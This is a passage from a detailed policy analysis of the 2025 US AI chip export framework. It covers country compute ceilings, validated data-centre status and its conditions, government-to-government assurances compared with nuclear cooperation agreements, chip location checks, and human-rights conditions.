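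Supporters of the rule could reply that this was deliberate. According to Patel, ByteDance and other Chinese companies were behind much of the construction. Goodrich described an Nvidia cluster hosted by the Malaysian company YTL Power, just across the border from Singapore, with a data centre run by the Chinese company GDS across the street. Microsoft and Oracle could still have built in Malaysia as validated end users. But unless they obtained the same status, Malaysian companies with no Chinese customers would have suffered because their neighbours did business with Chinese companies.

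The exclusion of Poland and Switzerland from the list of allies is harder to explain. BIS did not say how Poland, a NATO member, failed its tests for an ally. Goujon and colleagues object that the rule divided the European Union's internal market. A French company could buy chips under the licence exception for a data centre in Lyon but not for one in Kraków. A longer list of allies would have removed most of this objection, apparently with little harm to any of the four purposes.

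### Would buyers have turned to Chinese chips?

Industry critics of the framework warned that countries unable to buy American chips would buy Chinese ones. In January 2025 there was little sign of this. Goodrich knew of no data centre outside China with Chinese-made chips equal to 10,000 or 20,000 H100s. Heim had checked a database of about 700 AI systems, 260 of which listed their hardware, and found only two trained on Huawei's Ascend 910 chips. Buyers who switched to Chinese chips would also have had to rewrite much of their software, because most AI developers use Nvidia's programming tools.

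Chinese manufacturers have not caught up since then. In a 2026 comparison of Huawei and Nvidia, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. It expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, and without foreign supplies of it, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives similar figures, 4% for 2026 and 2% for 2027, even though it assumes that Huawei makes far more chips than most analysts expect. Huawei's own AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

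China therefore cannot replace the United States as the world's supplier. But it could fill one country's needs without matching a large share of Nvidia's output. The Council on Foreign Relations assumes that Huawei will make two million AI chips in 2026. If each had half the performance of an H100, together they would equal a million H100s, or 20 times the country ceiling. The Chinese government could send a small part of that to a few prominent projects abroad and claim that the American limits had failed. Goodrich anticipated this and suggested that Chinese companies could use Nvidia's slower H20 chips at home to free up Huawei's for export.

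China is unlikely to export many chips because its own demand is so high that Chinese companies have gone to great trouble and expense to smuggle in American ones. A frustrated buyer in Thailand would have been more likely to choose the H20 than a Chinese chip, since the H20 did not count towards the ceiling and works well for running models. Heim advised officials to keep checking whether China was still weak, because the rule could fail if they assumed that weakness would last.

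### The advantage for American cloud companies

Large American cloud companies could get around the ceiling most easily, because they have lawyers, security staff and experience of meeting US government standards. Patel expected those with worldwide validated status to "benefit massively". Jordan Schneider, the podcast's host, gave the example of Brunei, which would have to buy cloud services from Amazon instead of building its own AI data centre.

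Goodrich replied that he doubted a small cloud company in Nepal could meet the security requirements, and asked whether, in that case, it should be building an AI data centre at all. He also thought a country such as Thailand would gain more from spending $5 billion on helping banks, hospitals and utilities use AI than on owning the chips. Heim added that cloud companies can check who is using their chips and cut off their access, which nobody can do once a smuggler has the hardware.

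Those are good arguments for renting, but they also explain why some governments want their own chips. Washington or the cloud company can cut off a country that rents its computing power, and the country learns less than it would by running its own. Schneider cited a theory that the Chinese developer DeepSeek became so efficient partly because its parent company had run its own servers for 15 years.

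Although the ceiling was never enforced, the American companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle increased their combined share of the world's AI computing power from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Enforcement would probably have raised that share further. An administration trying to keep AI in American hands had little reason to see this as a drawback, but it weakened the claim that the rule was only about security.

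### Better algorithms

Any limit on chips becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with the same computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of operations needed for a given capability halves every year. A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in January 2025 would take a quarter as many in January 2027, and a cluster of 50,000 H100s could train it in about 15 days instead of 58.

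BIS accepted part of this, calling the number of training operations a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and saying it would consider better measures as they became available. It was also trying to delay the spread of each generation, which does not require the limit to hold forever. The companies with the largest clusters can use the better algorithms too, so a country at its ceiling would still lag behind them.

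A lasting gap is enough if the United States mainly wants to stay ahead. If the concern is that a particular capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, will reach more people, a fixed ceiling would only delay the spread, because a middle-group developer would still reach that capability eventually.

### Quotas agreed among many states

Chip quotas could also come from a treaty. Schneider compared the framework's limits on cloud companies with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3. Unlike that treaty, which limited the United States' own navy, the country ceiling it set in 2025 applied to around 150 other countries and did not limit the total number of chips on US territory.

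People who want international limits for the sake of safety usually fear instead that a sufficiently powerful AI could escape human control, which they think would be a disaster whichever country built it. In 2025 the AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed making it illegal for anyone to hold more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without monitoring by an international authority. Their limit would apply to each unmonitored cluster, in California as much as in Malaysia, rather than to a country's total. By their standard, a ceiling of 50,000 H100s would be thousands of times too high, and the lack of any ceiling for American developers would be a much bigger problem.

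A treaty of this kind would need China as a member, whereas one of the main purposes of the 2025 framework was to keep China behind. Governments could use some of the same methods for both, such as counting chips, recording their owners and inspecting data centres. This is broadly how nuclear inspectors already account for uranium. But under a treaty, American officials would have to let foreigners inspect American data centres, and Chinese officials would have to disclose how many chips Huawei had made and how many had been smuggled in.

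The two aims overlap for a while. BIS argued that holding back the spread of large clusters would leave time to develop safeguards, and people worried about losing control of AI might welcome that time. A ceiling on other countries makes everyone somewhat safer if American companies use their lead to test models more carefully, but if they use it to build more powerful models sooner, the ceiling protects their advantage and does little to reduce the danger.

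## Doubling the ceiling through agreements between governments

A government that wanted more than 790 million TPP could ask the United States for more. In return for "government-to-government assurances", the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could raise the country's ceiling to as much as 1.58 billion TPP, or about 99,800 H100s or 26,300 GB300s. The rule also let companies from middle-group countries become validated end users only if their government had an agreement with the United States, a requirement the White House left out of its fact sheet. For the few countries whose companies could afford very large data centres, this requirement mattered far more than the doubling.

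### What a government had to promise

The State and Commerce Departments could open talks themselves, or a licence applicant could prompt talks by asking for a higher ceiling. If the US government found the other government's assurances adequate, BIS would add the country to a public list and apply the higher ceiling. BIS wrote that ceilings "may be increased", so it could have offered a country a 20% increase instead of a doubling, or no increase at all.

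In explaining the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the assurances as a commitment to protect advanced chips in line with US national security interests. The White House wanted broader alignment on export controls, clean energy and technology security, to build "an international ecosystem of shared values" around AI. Export controls and technology security are clearly connected to diversion, because a country with its own law on re-exports can search containers and prosecute resellers. The connection with clean energy is harder to see. The White House may have been thinking of the electricity data centres use, but it did not explain, and BIS left energy out of the clause.

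BIS also left most of the practical terms open. A government could not tell from the rule whether it had to sign a binding treaty or could send a letter from a minister, how long its promises would last, or who would check them. BIS gave no scale for choosing between a 20% increase and a 100% one. It also did not explain what would happen if a government broke its word after buyers had bought chips up to the higher ceiling.

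Some vagueness helps a negotiator keep leverage, which is why the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) advised officials not to specify exactly which reforms would earn a country better treatment. But a government deciding whether to start talks needs at least a rough idea of what it would have to do, and in January 2025 the regulations did not provide one.

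### A condition for company status

Agreements between governments have a second function in Supplement No. 10, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) guidelines for validated end users. A company from the middle group could apply for national status, which covered its data centres in one country. Under paragraph 12, the company was eligible only if its government had an arrangement with the United States. If either government later withdrew, BIS could revoke the company's status.

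In § 748.15 of the same rule, however, BIS wrote that the US government "may" seek assurances before granting national status, which makes an agreement sound optional. That section also refers to a different government. Paragraph 12 concerns the company's own government, while § 748.15 concerns the government of the country where the company wants to operate. If a Malaysian company had applied to build in Kenya, officials could have asked for an agreement with Malaysia, Kenya or both, and BIS never had to settle which.

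It makes a large difference to what an agreement was worth. By the end of 2027, each company with national status could have held 5.064 billion TPP in a country, on top of the country's own ceiling. For a country with a fully doubled ceiling and two approved companies, the total is:

0.79 + 0.79 + (2 × 5.064) ≈ 11.7 billion TPP

| Position at the end of 2027 | Limit, in billions of TPP | H100 equivalents |
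|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0.79 | 50,000 |
| Agreement, ceiling doubled | 1.58 | 100,000 |
| Agreement and one approved company | 6.64 | 420,000 |
| Agreement and two approved companies | 11.71 | 740,000 |

These figures leave out small orders and the chips of American and allied cloud companies, which had separate limits. The doubling accounts for 0.79 billion of the last total, or about 7%.

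If officials had followed paragraph 12, signing an agreement would have raised this country's limit from 0.79 billion to 11.7 billion TPP, a gain of 10.9 billion. If they had treated agreements as optional, its two companies could have qualified without one, and signing would have added only the 0.79 billion from the doubling, about a fourteenth as much.

Paragraph 12 is the more specific of the two passages and states a condition explicitly, so a cautious government would have planned on the assumption that it applied. On that reading, access to the company route was worth more than the doubling, except at the very beginning. By the second quarter of 2025, one company's allowance exceeded the amount the doubling added, and by the end of that year a single approved company could have held as much as a country with a doubled ceiling.

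Few countries, however, could have afforded to fill the larger company allowances. At roughly $25,000 for an H100, the price implied by CSIS's estimate, filling two of them would have cost about $16 billion. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and India have companies that might spend that much, but most countries in the middle group do not. The doubling would also have given hospitals, banks and ministries more room under ordinary licences, whereas a company allowance belonged only to the company that had passed the American review.

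A government could also get large data centres without signing an agreement, because American and allied cloud companies with worldwide validated status did not need one. The White House expected each of these companies to be able to place hundreds of thousands of chips abroad. A country that was content to rent from Microsoft therefore had little reason to negotiate. An agreement was mainly useful to governments that wanted domestic companies to own the chips.

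### The clause as a bargain

BIS hoped to avoid another case like that of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. In 2024, officials spent months negotiating chip licences for G42, which sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft in return for access to Nvidia chips. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) reports that most parties found the process frustrating, and that officials wanted standard approvals because separate deals for each country would not scale.

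The doubling clause looks like a standard offer of this kind. Washington would get better protection for the chips and a foreign government's signature on the promise. The partner would get more chips and, under paragraph 12, a chance for its companies to grow. China could export very few chips of its own, so the partner had no equally good supplier.

The reward required no aid money and no vote in Congress, and American companies would have earned about $1.25 billion from each country that filled the extra allowance with H100s. The main drawback for Washington was the added risk that some of those chips would be diverted. The United States had also created the shortage it was offering to relieve, so officials in Warsaw or New Delhi could reasonably have resented making concessions to loosen a limit that had not existed a week earlier.

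A fixed maximum also works poorly as a reward, because it is useless to small countries and too little for the largest. Carnegie thought India would probably reach its ceiling quickly, and recommended giving it a higher starting ceiling, with further increases available by agreement. BIS could vary its conditions, demanding strict customs controls from a known smuggling hub and very little from Portugal, but it could not raise a country's ceiling by more than 100% without changing the regulation.

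One advantage of the published limit was that American negotiators could point to it when refusing to go higher, and governments that signed early did not have to worry that a neighbour would hold out for triple. Without a limit, each deal becomes the starting point for the next country's demands. Carnegie also warned that Washington might trade a strategic technology for something trivial, such as larger purchases of American soybeans.

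BIS had wanted to simplify the process by approving trusted companies in bulk, but paragraph 12 partly undid this by making every first applicant from a new country wait for an agreement between two governments. A company in Chile could have met all the security requirements and still not been approved because diplomats had not yet negotiated an agreement with Chile. Carnegie doubted that the State and Commerce Departments could handle dozens of negotiations at once. BIS could have avoided a queue by publishing a model agreement for low-risk countries to sign and reserving diplomats for the difficult countries.

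### How each side could break the deal

Chips are hard to recover after export. Suppose a government promises strict controls, its buyers import another 50,000 H100s within a year, and its customs officers then enforce the controls less strictly. The United States can refuse further licences, but the country has already used its whole allowance through 2027, so there is none left to withhold. BIS could have protected itself by raising the ceiling in stages, say by 25% a year, since the clause allowed any increase up to 100%.

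The company allowances gave Washington more leverage because they grew every quarter until the start of 2027. A government that cheated in 2025 would have put most of its companies' future growth at risk. But paragraph 12 only allowed BIS to withdraw a company's status, and did not cover the chips already in the company's data centres.

Paragraph 12 also allowed BIS to stop cloud companies with worldwide status from operating in a country after an agreement had ended. A country that signed and later withdrew might therefore lose Microsoft as well as its own companies' status, while a country that never signed could still host Microsoft. This gave a hesitant government some reason not to sign, although BIS could impose extra conditions on entry to any country. Forcing out a cloud company would also have been awkward, since an American company would have lost its investment because of a quarrel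 between two governments.

The partner also had to worry about whether the United States would keep its promises. A new president took office five days after the rule appeared in the Federal Register, and in May 2025 BIS dropped the framework and promised a replacement. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the head of BIS was telling Congress that the administration no longer intended to write one. A government that had rushed to tighten its export laws in February 2025 would have gained no extra quota by May, because BIS was not enforcing a ceiling on any country.

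### What governments wanted instead

No country appeared under the heading for countries that had given assurances in the 25 February version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025). The list was still empty on 28 July in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), a private website's copy of the regulations. An empty list does not rule out talks, but it shows that BIS had not raised any country's ceiling under the clause. Before the framework, Biden officials had also tried and failed to reach a wider agreement with the United Arab Emirates.

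This is weak evidence about whether the offer was attractive. BIS dropped the framework before exporters had to comply with it, and no country was close to using up its three-year allowance. Governments also had good reason to wait and see what the new administration did.

The Carnegie Endowment reports that India and Israel objected to their exclusion from the most favoured group, and the law firm Steptoe lists Poland among the aggrieved countries. These governments wanted the uncapped terms that Germany and Japan had, rather than a doubled ceiling. BIS had no procedure for promoting a country from the middle group, however good its assurances. Nineteen of NATO's 32 members were in that group, and for them a doubled quota would have confirmed a ranking they disputed.

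Carnegie proposed admitting the whole European Union, Israel, Switzerland and Iceland to the favoured group at once, and telling all other countries that promotion was possible. Promotion would have been a stronger incentive than doubling the ceiling, but riskier for Washington, because a promoted country would have no ceiling left to bargain over. BIS could have reduced the risk by making promotion temporary.

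The United Arab Emirates eventually got individual terms, which the doubling clause could not have provided. It negotiated chip volumes with the Trump administration, and a rule in the Federal Register (2026) exempted its government agencies and a list of approved companies from the chip licence requirement.

### Nuclear cooperation agreements

American officials had asked for security assurances before, including for supercomputers during the Cold War, but the most developed model is the nuclear cooperation agreement. Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a country generally needs one before American companies can sell it reactors or reactor fuel. As with the 2025 framework, the exporter still needs a licence for the sale even when an agreement is in place.

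Congress wrote the required terms into the law and tightened them in 1978, four years after India tested a nuclear device. The partner must promise to guard American material and equipment properly, not to use them for explosives or any other military purpose, and to get American consent before passing them on or enriching or reprocessing the material. A country without recognised nuclear weapons must also let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all its nuclear material, including what it bought elsewhere. If such a country tests a weapon or ends its inspection agreement, the United States can demand the return of American material and equipment. Safeguards on American material continue after the cooperation agreement expires.

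The president must send each agreement to Congress with an assessment of the risk that it will help spread nuclear weapons. An agreement that contains all the required terms can take effect after 90 days of continuous session unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it. Congress must vote to approve an agreement that lacks a required term, as it did in 2008 for India, which had not opened all its nuclear sites to inspectors.

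Unlike nuclear agreements, the doubling clause included no minimum terms, no vote for Congress and no right to take the chips back. BIS could therefore have acted faster than nuclear negotiators do, but a later administration could also drop the arrangement, and one did within months. A foreign government that has to change its own laws would probably prefer a slower agreement that is harder to abandon.

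Even with better drafting, a chip agreement could not copy the nuclear one in full. IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium, seal containers and take dust samples that show how far a plant has enriched its material. Inspectors could similarly count chips, which would show if a smuggler had emptied a data centre. But they could not tell by looking at a chip whether someone had used it in the previous month to run a hospital's software or to train a model for a foreign army. A Chinese company can also rent a chip in Malaysia and use it remotely, which is impossible with uranium. There is also no international agency for chips, so the inspectors would probably be American officials or private auditors, whom many governments would be less willing to admit than IAEA inspectors.

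Chips also differ from reactors in how long they stay useful. A reactor runs for decades and needs new fuel, which gives the supplier lasting leverage over the buyer. A chip needs only electricity and may be outdated within a few years, so a right to demand its return would lose much of its value during a legal dispute. The supplier's leverage comes from the next generation of chips, which the buyer will want if it hopes to keep up.

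Section 123 also has no national quota. A partner can buy as much reactor fuel as it has a peaceful use for, if it follows the conditions and admits inspectors. Under the 2025 framework, BIS placed its detailed conditions on companies and used agreements between governments only to raise a country's chip ceiling. A chip agreement closer to the nuclear model would have required the partner to register every large cluster and open it to inspection, which would have reduced Washington's need for a ceiling.

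## Company applications and human-rights conditions

BIS was approving trusted buyers in advance long before it controlled AI chips. Its *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) introduced the validated end user as part of a wider rewrite of the rules on trade with China, and India became eligible later that year. BIS's *Validated End User Program FAQs* explains that once BIS had approved a company, any exporter could ship it the listed goods without applying for a licence for each order. Companies in China could use the goods only for civil purposes, while those in India could also use them for military purposes.

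This kind of trust can end easily. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC was one of the first five companies BIS approved, but in 2020 the Commerce Department restricted exports to it because of suspected links to the Chinese military. In 2025 BIS removed the Chinese factories of the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix from the programme, without accusing either company of breaking its conditions. BIS expected the removals to lead to about 1,000 extra licence applications a year.

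A rule in the Federal Register (2024) opened the programme to data centres in October 2024. BIS thought well-guarded data centres could use advanced chips safely, even in the countries it had brought under the licence requirement a year earlier. The applicant's government had to give assurances to the US government. BIS would then send the company a letter listing the goods it could receive and the conditions, which officials would set according to the risk. The rule set no standard allowance, and a company could not know in advance exactly what it would have to promise.

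In January 2025 BIS published a standard set of conditions and divided data-centre status into two types, universal and national. Universal status was for companies based in the United States or one of the 18 allies and covered data centres almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries. National status covered one country at a time and was also open to companies from the middle group.

### The national schedule

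A company with national status had a separate allowance in each country where BIS approved it. *Computational Resource Control*, an analysis from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, sets out the schedule of allowances. Each figure is a running total, so a company that bought nothing in 2025 could still use that year's allowance in 2026.

| Period | Allowance, in TPP | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
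| First quarter of 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
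| All of 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

BIS seems to have planned in round numbers of H100s and then converted them to TPP, because every figure is an exact multiple of 15,825 TPP. The allowance grows by 20,000 chips a quarter at first and by 50,000 a quarter from spring 2026. MP-IDSA thought the conversion might need to use the H100's advertised speed with sparsity, which would halve all the chip numbers, but BIS does not count sparsity.

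*BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a client note from the law firm Gibson Dunn, explains that BIS designed the national schedule to keep clusters built under it about a year, or one generation, behind the frontier. The gap would probably have been wider. Even if xAI had used only half of its 660,000 H100 equivalents for one training run at the end of 2025, a company on the national schedule could not have built a cluster that size by the end of 2027.

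The allowance was still large enough to train a model well above 10²⁶ operations, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also restricted how validated companies could use their chips. Without its permission, they could not train unpublished models above that threshold in middle-group countries, or rent chips to a company from one of those countries for that purpose. They could fine-tune such a model (train it further) using up to 25% of the operations that went into the original. This limit is high, since a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations could be fine-tuned with another 10²⁶. BIS said that none of its conditions prevented a company from publishing a model's weights, but did not explain whether a company could train a model above the threshold if it promised to publish the result.

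### Location limits for universal status

American and allied companies with universal status had no fixed allowance. BIS limited the share of their computing power that they could place abroad. Take an American company with a million H100 equivalents:

| Location | Limit | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50% | At least 500,000 |
| All countries outside the United States and the 18 allies | At most 25% | At most 250,000 |
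| Any one of those countries | At most 7% | At most 70,000 |

An allied company had to observe the 25% and 7% limits but did not have to keep half its chips at home. Under the 7% limit, either kind of company needed at least four middle-group countries to use its full 25%. Both kinds had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries.

The limits were generous for big companies but almost useless for small ones. An American cloud company with 20,000 H100s could have placed 1,400 of them in Malaysia, fewer than a Malaysian university could have bought in a year under the small-order exception. A young company that wanted to build mainly in Malaysia would have done better to apply for national status, which was also open to American firms.

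These chips did not count towards the host country's ceiling, so ten companies of the size in the table could have put 700,000 H100 equivalents in Malaysia, 14 times its ceiling.

Gibson Dunn found no precedent in the US export regulations for requiring a company to keep part of its computing power in particular places, and compared the requirement with American efforts to bring chip manufacturing home. The required shares make more sense as a way of keeping most of the industry in the United States than as a security measure. Having few chips in Texas doesn't make a company's chips in Malaysia easier to steal, and a company that doubled its American capacity could double its Malaysian capacity too, even though this would increase the risk in Malaysia.

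### What an application involved

Suppose an Indian cloud company had wanted to put 20,000 GB300s in a data centre in Mumbai. The order would have totalled 1.2 billion TPP, which would have fitted within the national schedule from the third quarter of 2025. The company that owned the chips had to apply, even if another firm owned the building or employed the guards. BIS could demand written assurances from those firms.

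BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* required applicants to describe their owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, explain why they needed the chips, and disclose dealings with governments and armed forces. Applicants for national status also had to name their current and potential customers, unless the law prevented it. An Indian company would therefore have had to give US officials its customer list, while Microsoft, applying for universal status, would not.

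The conditions, in Supplement No. 10, fill more than two pages of the Federal Register, and many of them concern China. The Indian company could have no ties, including joint research, to the military and intelligence services that BIS restricts. It had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. It also had to follow American rules on investing in Chinese technology as if it were an American company. It had to report any stake held by a Chinese investor, except for very small holdings if it was listed on an allied stock exchange.

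The data centre had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest security standard that US agencies use for unclassified cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. BIS also required windowless server rooms and either round-the-clock patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The company needed procedures to prevent anyone, possibly including its own government, from seizing the chips.

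Some of the rules dealt with model theft. If a connection could transfer a restricted model's weights out of the building within six months, the company had to limit it to a narrow interface for purposes such as answering questions. For one terabyte of weights, the rule covered any connection faster than about 63 kilobytes per second, which is slower than an ordinary home internet line.

Staff with unescorted access had to pass a background check. BIS told companies to exclude anyone who had worked for the government, army or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country. A former Alibaba engineer, for example, would have needed extra vetting but could still get the job. The rule was crude in places. Read literally, it excluded a technician who had once worked for a Cypriot ministry, because Gibson Dunn's list of arms-embargoed countries includes Cyprus, an EU member.

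A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy would decide on the application. BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* required a unanimous vote to approve a company but only a majority to remove one. Any one department could therefore block the Indian company's application, but could not by itself prevent the company from losing its status later.

After approval, the company had to report the chips at each facility to BIS every February and August, including any it had lost, damaged, moved or resold. It had to keep records for five years and let US officials inspect its sites. It could lose its status worldwide for a serious breach.

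BIS did not require companies to comply with the paragraphs on data-centre security, AI-specific security and staff checks until 15 January 2026. Companies needed a credible security plan or a good record to be approved, but one that qualified early in 2025 could have imported the equivalent of 100,000 H100s before it had to show an assessor that the plan worked.

### Checking where the chips are

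National applicants also had to explain how they would verify that their chips were still in the approved country. BIS gave the example of timing signals between the chips and nearby secure servers. A signal in optical fibre travels roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. A response from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 38 milliseconds.

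A slow answer is much weaker evidence, since the network may just be busy. The method also cannot reliably determine which side of a nearby border a chip is on, and Malaysia's largest cluster of data centres is just across the water from Singapore. The chip needs a secret key that nobody can copy. Otherwise, a smuggler could move the chip and leave a cheap computer to answer in its place. Even a perfect location check would not show who was using the chip, since a Chinese company could rent it over the internet without moving it from where BIS had approved it.

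Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, proposed a broader requirement. As introduced, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location checks on advanced chips before export, whoever the buyer was. Sellers would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved somewhere unauthorised or tampered with. This would help with the small buyers and shell companies that the 2025 framework did little about. However, a legal requirement could also make foreign buyers more suspicious of American hardware. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over possible "backdoors" in its H20 chips and cited the American tracking proposals. Nvidia later built optional location software, which buyers planning to smuggle chips would not install.

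### What the human-rights conditions required

The Bureau of Industry and Security listed human-rights violations, such as mass surveillance, among the dangers of advanced AI when it introduced the framework. The White House added that countries of concern were already using AI, including some made in the United States, to commit such violations. Most of the framework dealt with other dangers, and it addressed human rights mainly in two paragraphs of the conditions for validated companies.

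Under paragraph 1, an applicant needed either a "demonstrated track record" of respecting human rights or a credible plan to respect them, together with a feasible plan for the country where it wanted to build. A young company with no record could therefore qualify on the strength of its plan. Applicants could easily declare that they met this condition, because BIS did not say what the plan had to contain. The list of application materials in Supplement No. 8 covers topics from network architecture to staff training but has no question about human rights.

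Paragraph 9 made the company responsible for ensuring that nobody used its chips, or any other goods under US export rules, to support activities that enable human-rights abuses or the repression of democracy. BIS's examples were censorship, arbitrary or unlawful surveillance, and abusive schemes to collect and analyse genetic data. BIS could also name particular military or intelligence bodies that the company must not serve.

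Neither paragraph gave anyone outside the company much of a way to check whether it had kept its commitments. The company had to monitor itself and report its own failures. BIS could audit its records but did not have to, and the conditions did not specify what evidence of abuse auditors should look for.

| Subject | Declaration | Duty | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre security | Security plan | Meet FedRAMP High | Outside assessment every year; possible BIS audit |
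| Location of chips | Method of verification | Keep chips where BIS has approved them | Accounts twice a year; possible US inspection |
| Human rights | Credible plan or good record | Prevent any support for abuses | Company's own monitoring; possible BIS audit |

Human-rights conditions are harder to verify than security conditions. FedRAMP High consists of more than 400 specific controls, and an assessor can test whether a door locks or a server keeps logs. No comparable list exists for human rights, and the terms are open to dispute, since surveillance that looks arbitrary to an American official may be lawful where the data centre stands. A cloud company also often cannot see what its customers are computing, and customers with nothing to hide have good reasons to want that privacy. The owner of a data centre might therefore have to monitor its customers to prove that none of them is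 using it for surveillance.

BIS could have asked for more, such as a yearly outside assessment of each company's human-rights practices. An assessor could check whether a company investigates police and intelligence customers before signing a contract, whether it has ever refused one, and whether people who think they have been harmed can complain. The Global Network Initiative, whose members include Google and Microsoft, already has outside assessors review how companies respond to government demands for censorship and user data. A similar yearly review would cost little compared with a data centre full of GB300s.

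The hardest case would have been a company whose own government wanted the chips for surveillance, since an Emirati or Vietnamese cloud company cannot easily refuse its interior ministry. The agreement between governments that national applicants generally needed was the obvious place to address this, but the assurances BIS described there were about protecting chips.

The paragraphs also covered only validated companies. A police force could have bought up to 1,700 H100s a year under the small-order exception without making any of the commitments the paragraphs required. Scanning a city's cameras for faces takes far less computing power than training a frontier model, so a repressive government could have done much of what it might want with chips bought under the exception.

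### Human-rights tests in other export law

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires licences to export "crime control" items such as handcuffs and fingerprint analysers. Officials generally approve these licences unless there is civil disorder in the country or a risk that the buyer will use the items to abuse human rights. In 2020 BIS told officials to consider human rights when reviewing licences for most other controlled goods too, so they could take a buyer's record into account each time it applied for chips.

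A validated company applies once, so its shipments do not go through this repeated review. BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, which sets out the older rules, avoids this problem for crime-control items by excluding them from the programme, so each shipment of them still needs its own licence. An approved data centre could not use its status to obtain a controlled fingerprint analyser, but it could obtain hundreds of thousands of chips capable of matching fingerprints.

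The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation takes a narrower approach, covering "cyber-surveillance items", which are products specially designed for covert surveillance of people through their data and communications. Even if such a product is not on the EU's control list, the exporter needs a licence once its government warns that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter whose own investigation reveals such a purpose must tell the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence for that sale. The rule would rarely apply to AI chips, because general-purpose chips are not specially designed for covert surveillance.

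In 2023 the United States and about two dozen other countries endorsed a code of conduct on export controls and human rights. They promised to consider human rights when licensing technology that buyers might misuse, to share information, and to encourage companies to investigate their customers. The code is voluntary and has no inspectors. Paragraph 9 went further than the code or the EU regulation by making a foreign company answerable for what its customers did after the chips arrived. It is unclear whether BIS could have detected a violation.

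### Do such conditions change what companies do?

The most encouraging case is Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network equipment. BIS cut it off from most American goods in February 2024 because Egypt's government had used its products for censorship and to target dissidents. By October, Sandvine had pulled out of 32 countries, was leaving another 24, and had added human-rights experts to its leadership. BIS then lifted the restriction. Sandvine could regain access to American technology by taking steps that outsiders could verify, such as closing operations in named countries.

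Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, reacted differently. The United States restricted exports to it in 2019 over the company's role in the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Its annual revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to 89 billion in 2023. Hikvision had a large market at home, and its most important customers were the authorities whose conduct Washington objected to. Like Sandvine, the buyers of AI chips in the middle group had no good substitute for American technology.

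The 2025 framework relied on companies to find abuses by their own customers, and a case from Microsoft's cloud business suggests how hard that can be. Microsoft prohibited customers from using its services for mass surveillance of civilians, and in May 2025 it said its reviews had found no evidence of anyone using its technology to harm people in Gaza. In August, the *Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing a huge archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft investigated again, found support for parts of the story, and cut off some of the unit's services in September. The prohibition gave Microsoft grounds to act, but journalists had to find the evidence.

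The China conditions were probably easier to enforce than the human-rights conditions. G42 removed its Huawei equipment to get Nvidia chips, and an inspector can see whether a rack contains Huawei equipment. Inspecting the servers would not show whether a customer was using them to screen for cancer or to identify dissidents.

### What happened to the programme

BIS does not appear to have approved a single data-centre company under the framework, so there is no direct evidence of how the conditions would have worked. BIS dropped the framework eight months before the main security requirements were due to take effect. Companies had little reason to rebuild their server rooms or disclose their customers for a status that might soon be worthless. A large buyer could also still apply for an ordinary licence where it needed one.

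The location limits and human-rights paragraphs were still in BIS regulations in August 2026, more than a year after officials had stopped enforcing the framework. A November 2026 rule then removed the data-centre status, according to Gayed (2026) in the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*.

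## Quotas and supercomputer agreements in the Cold War

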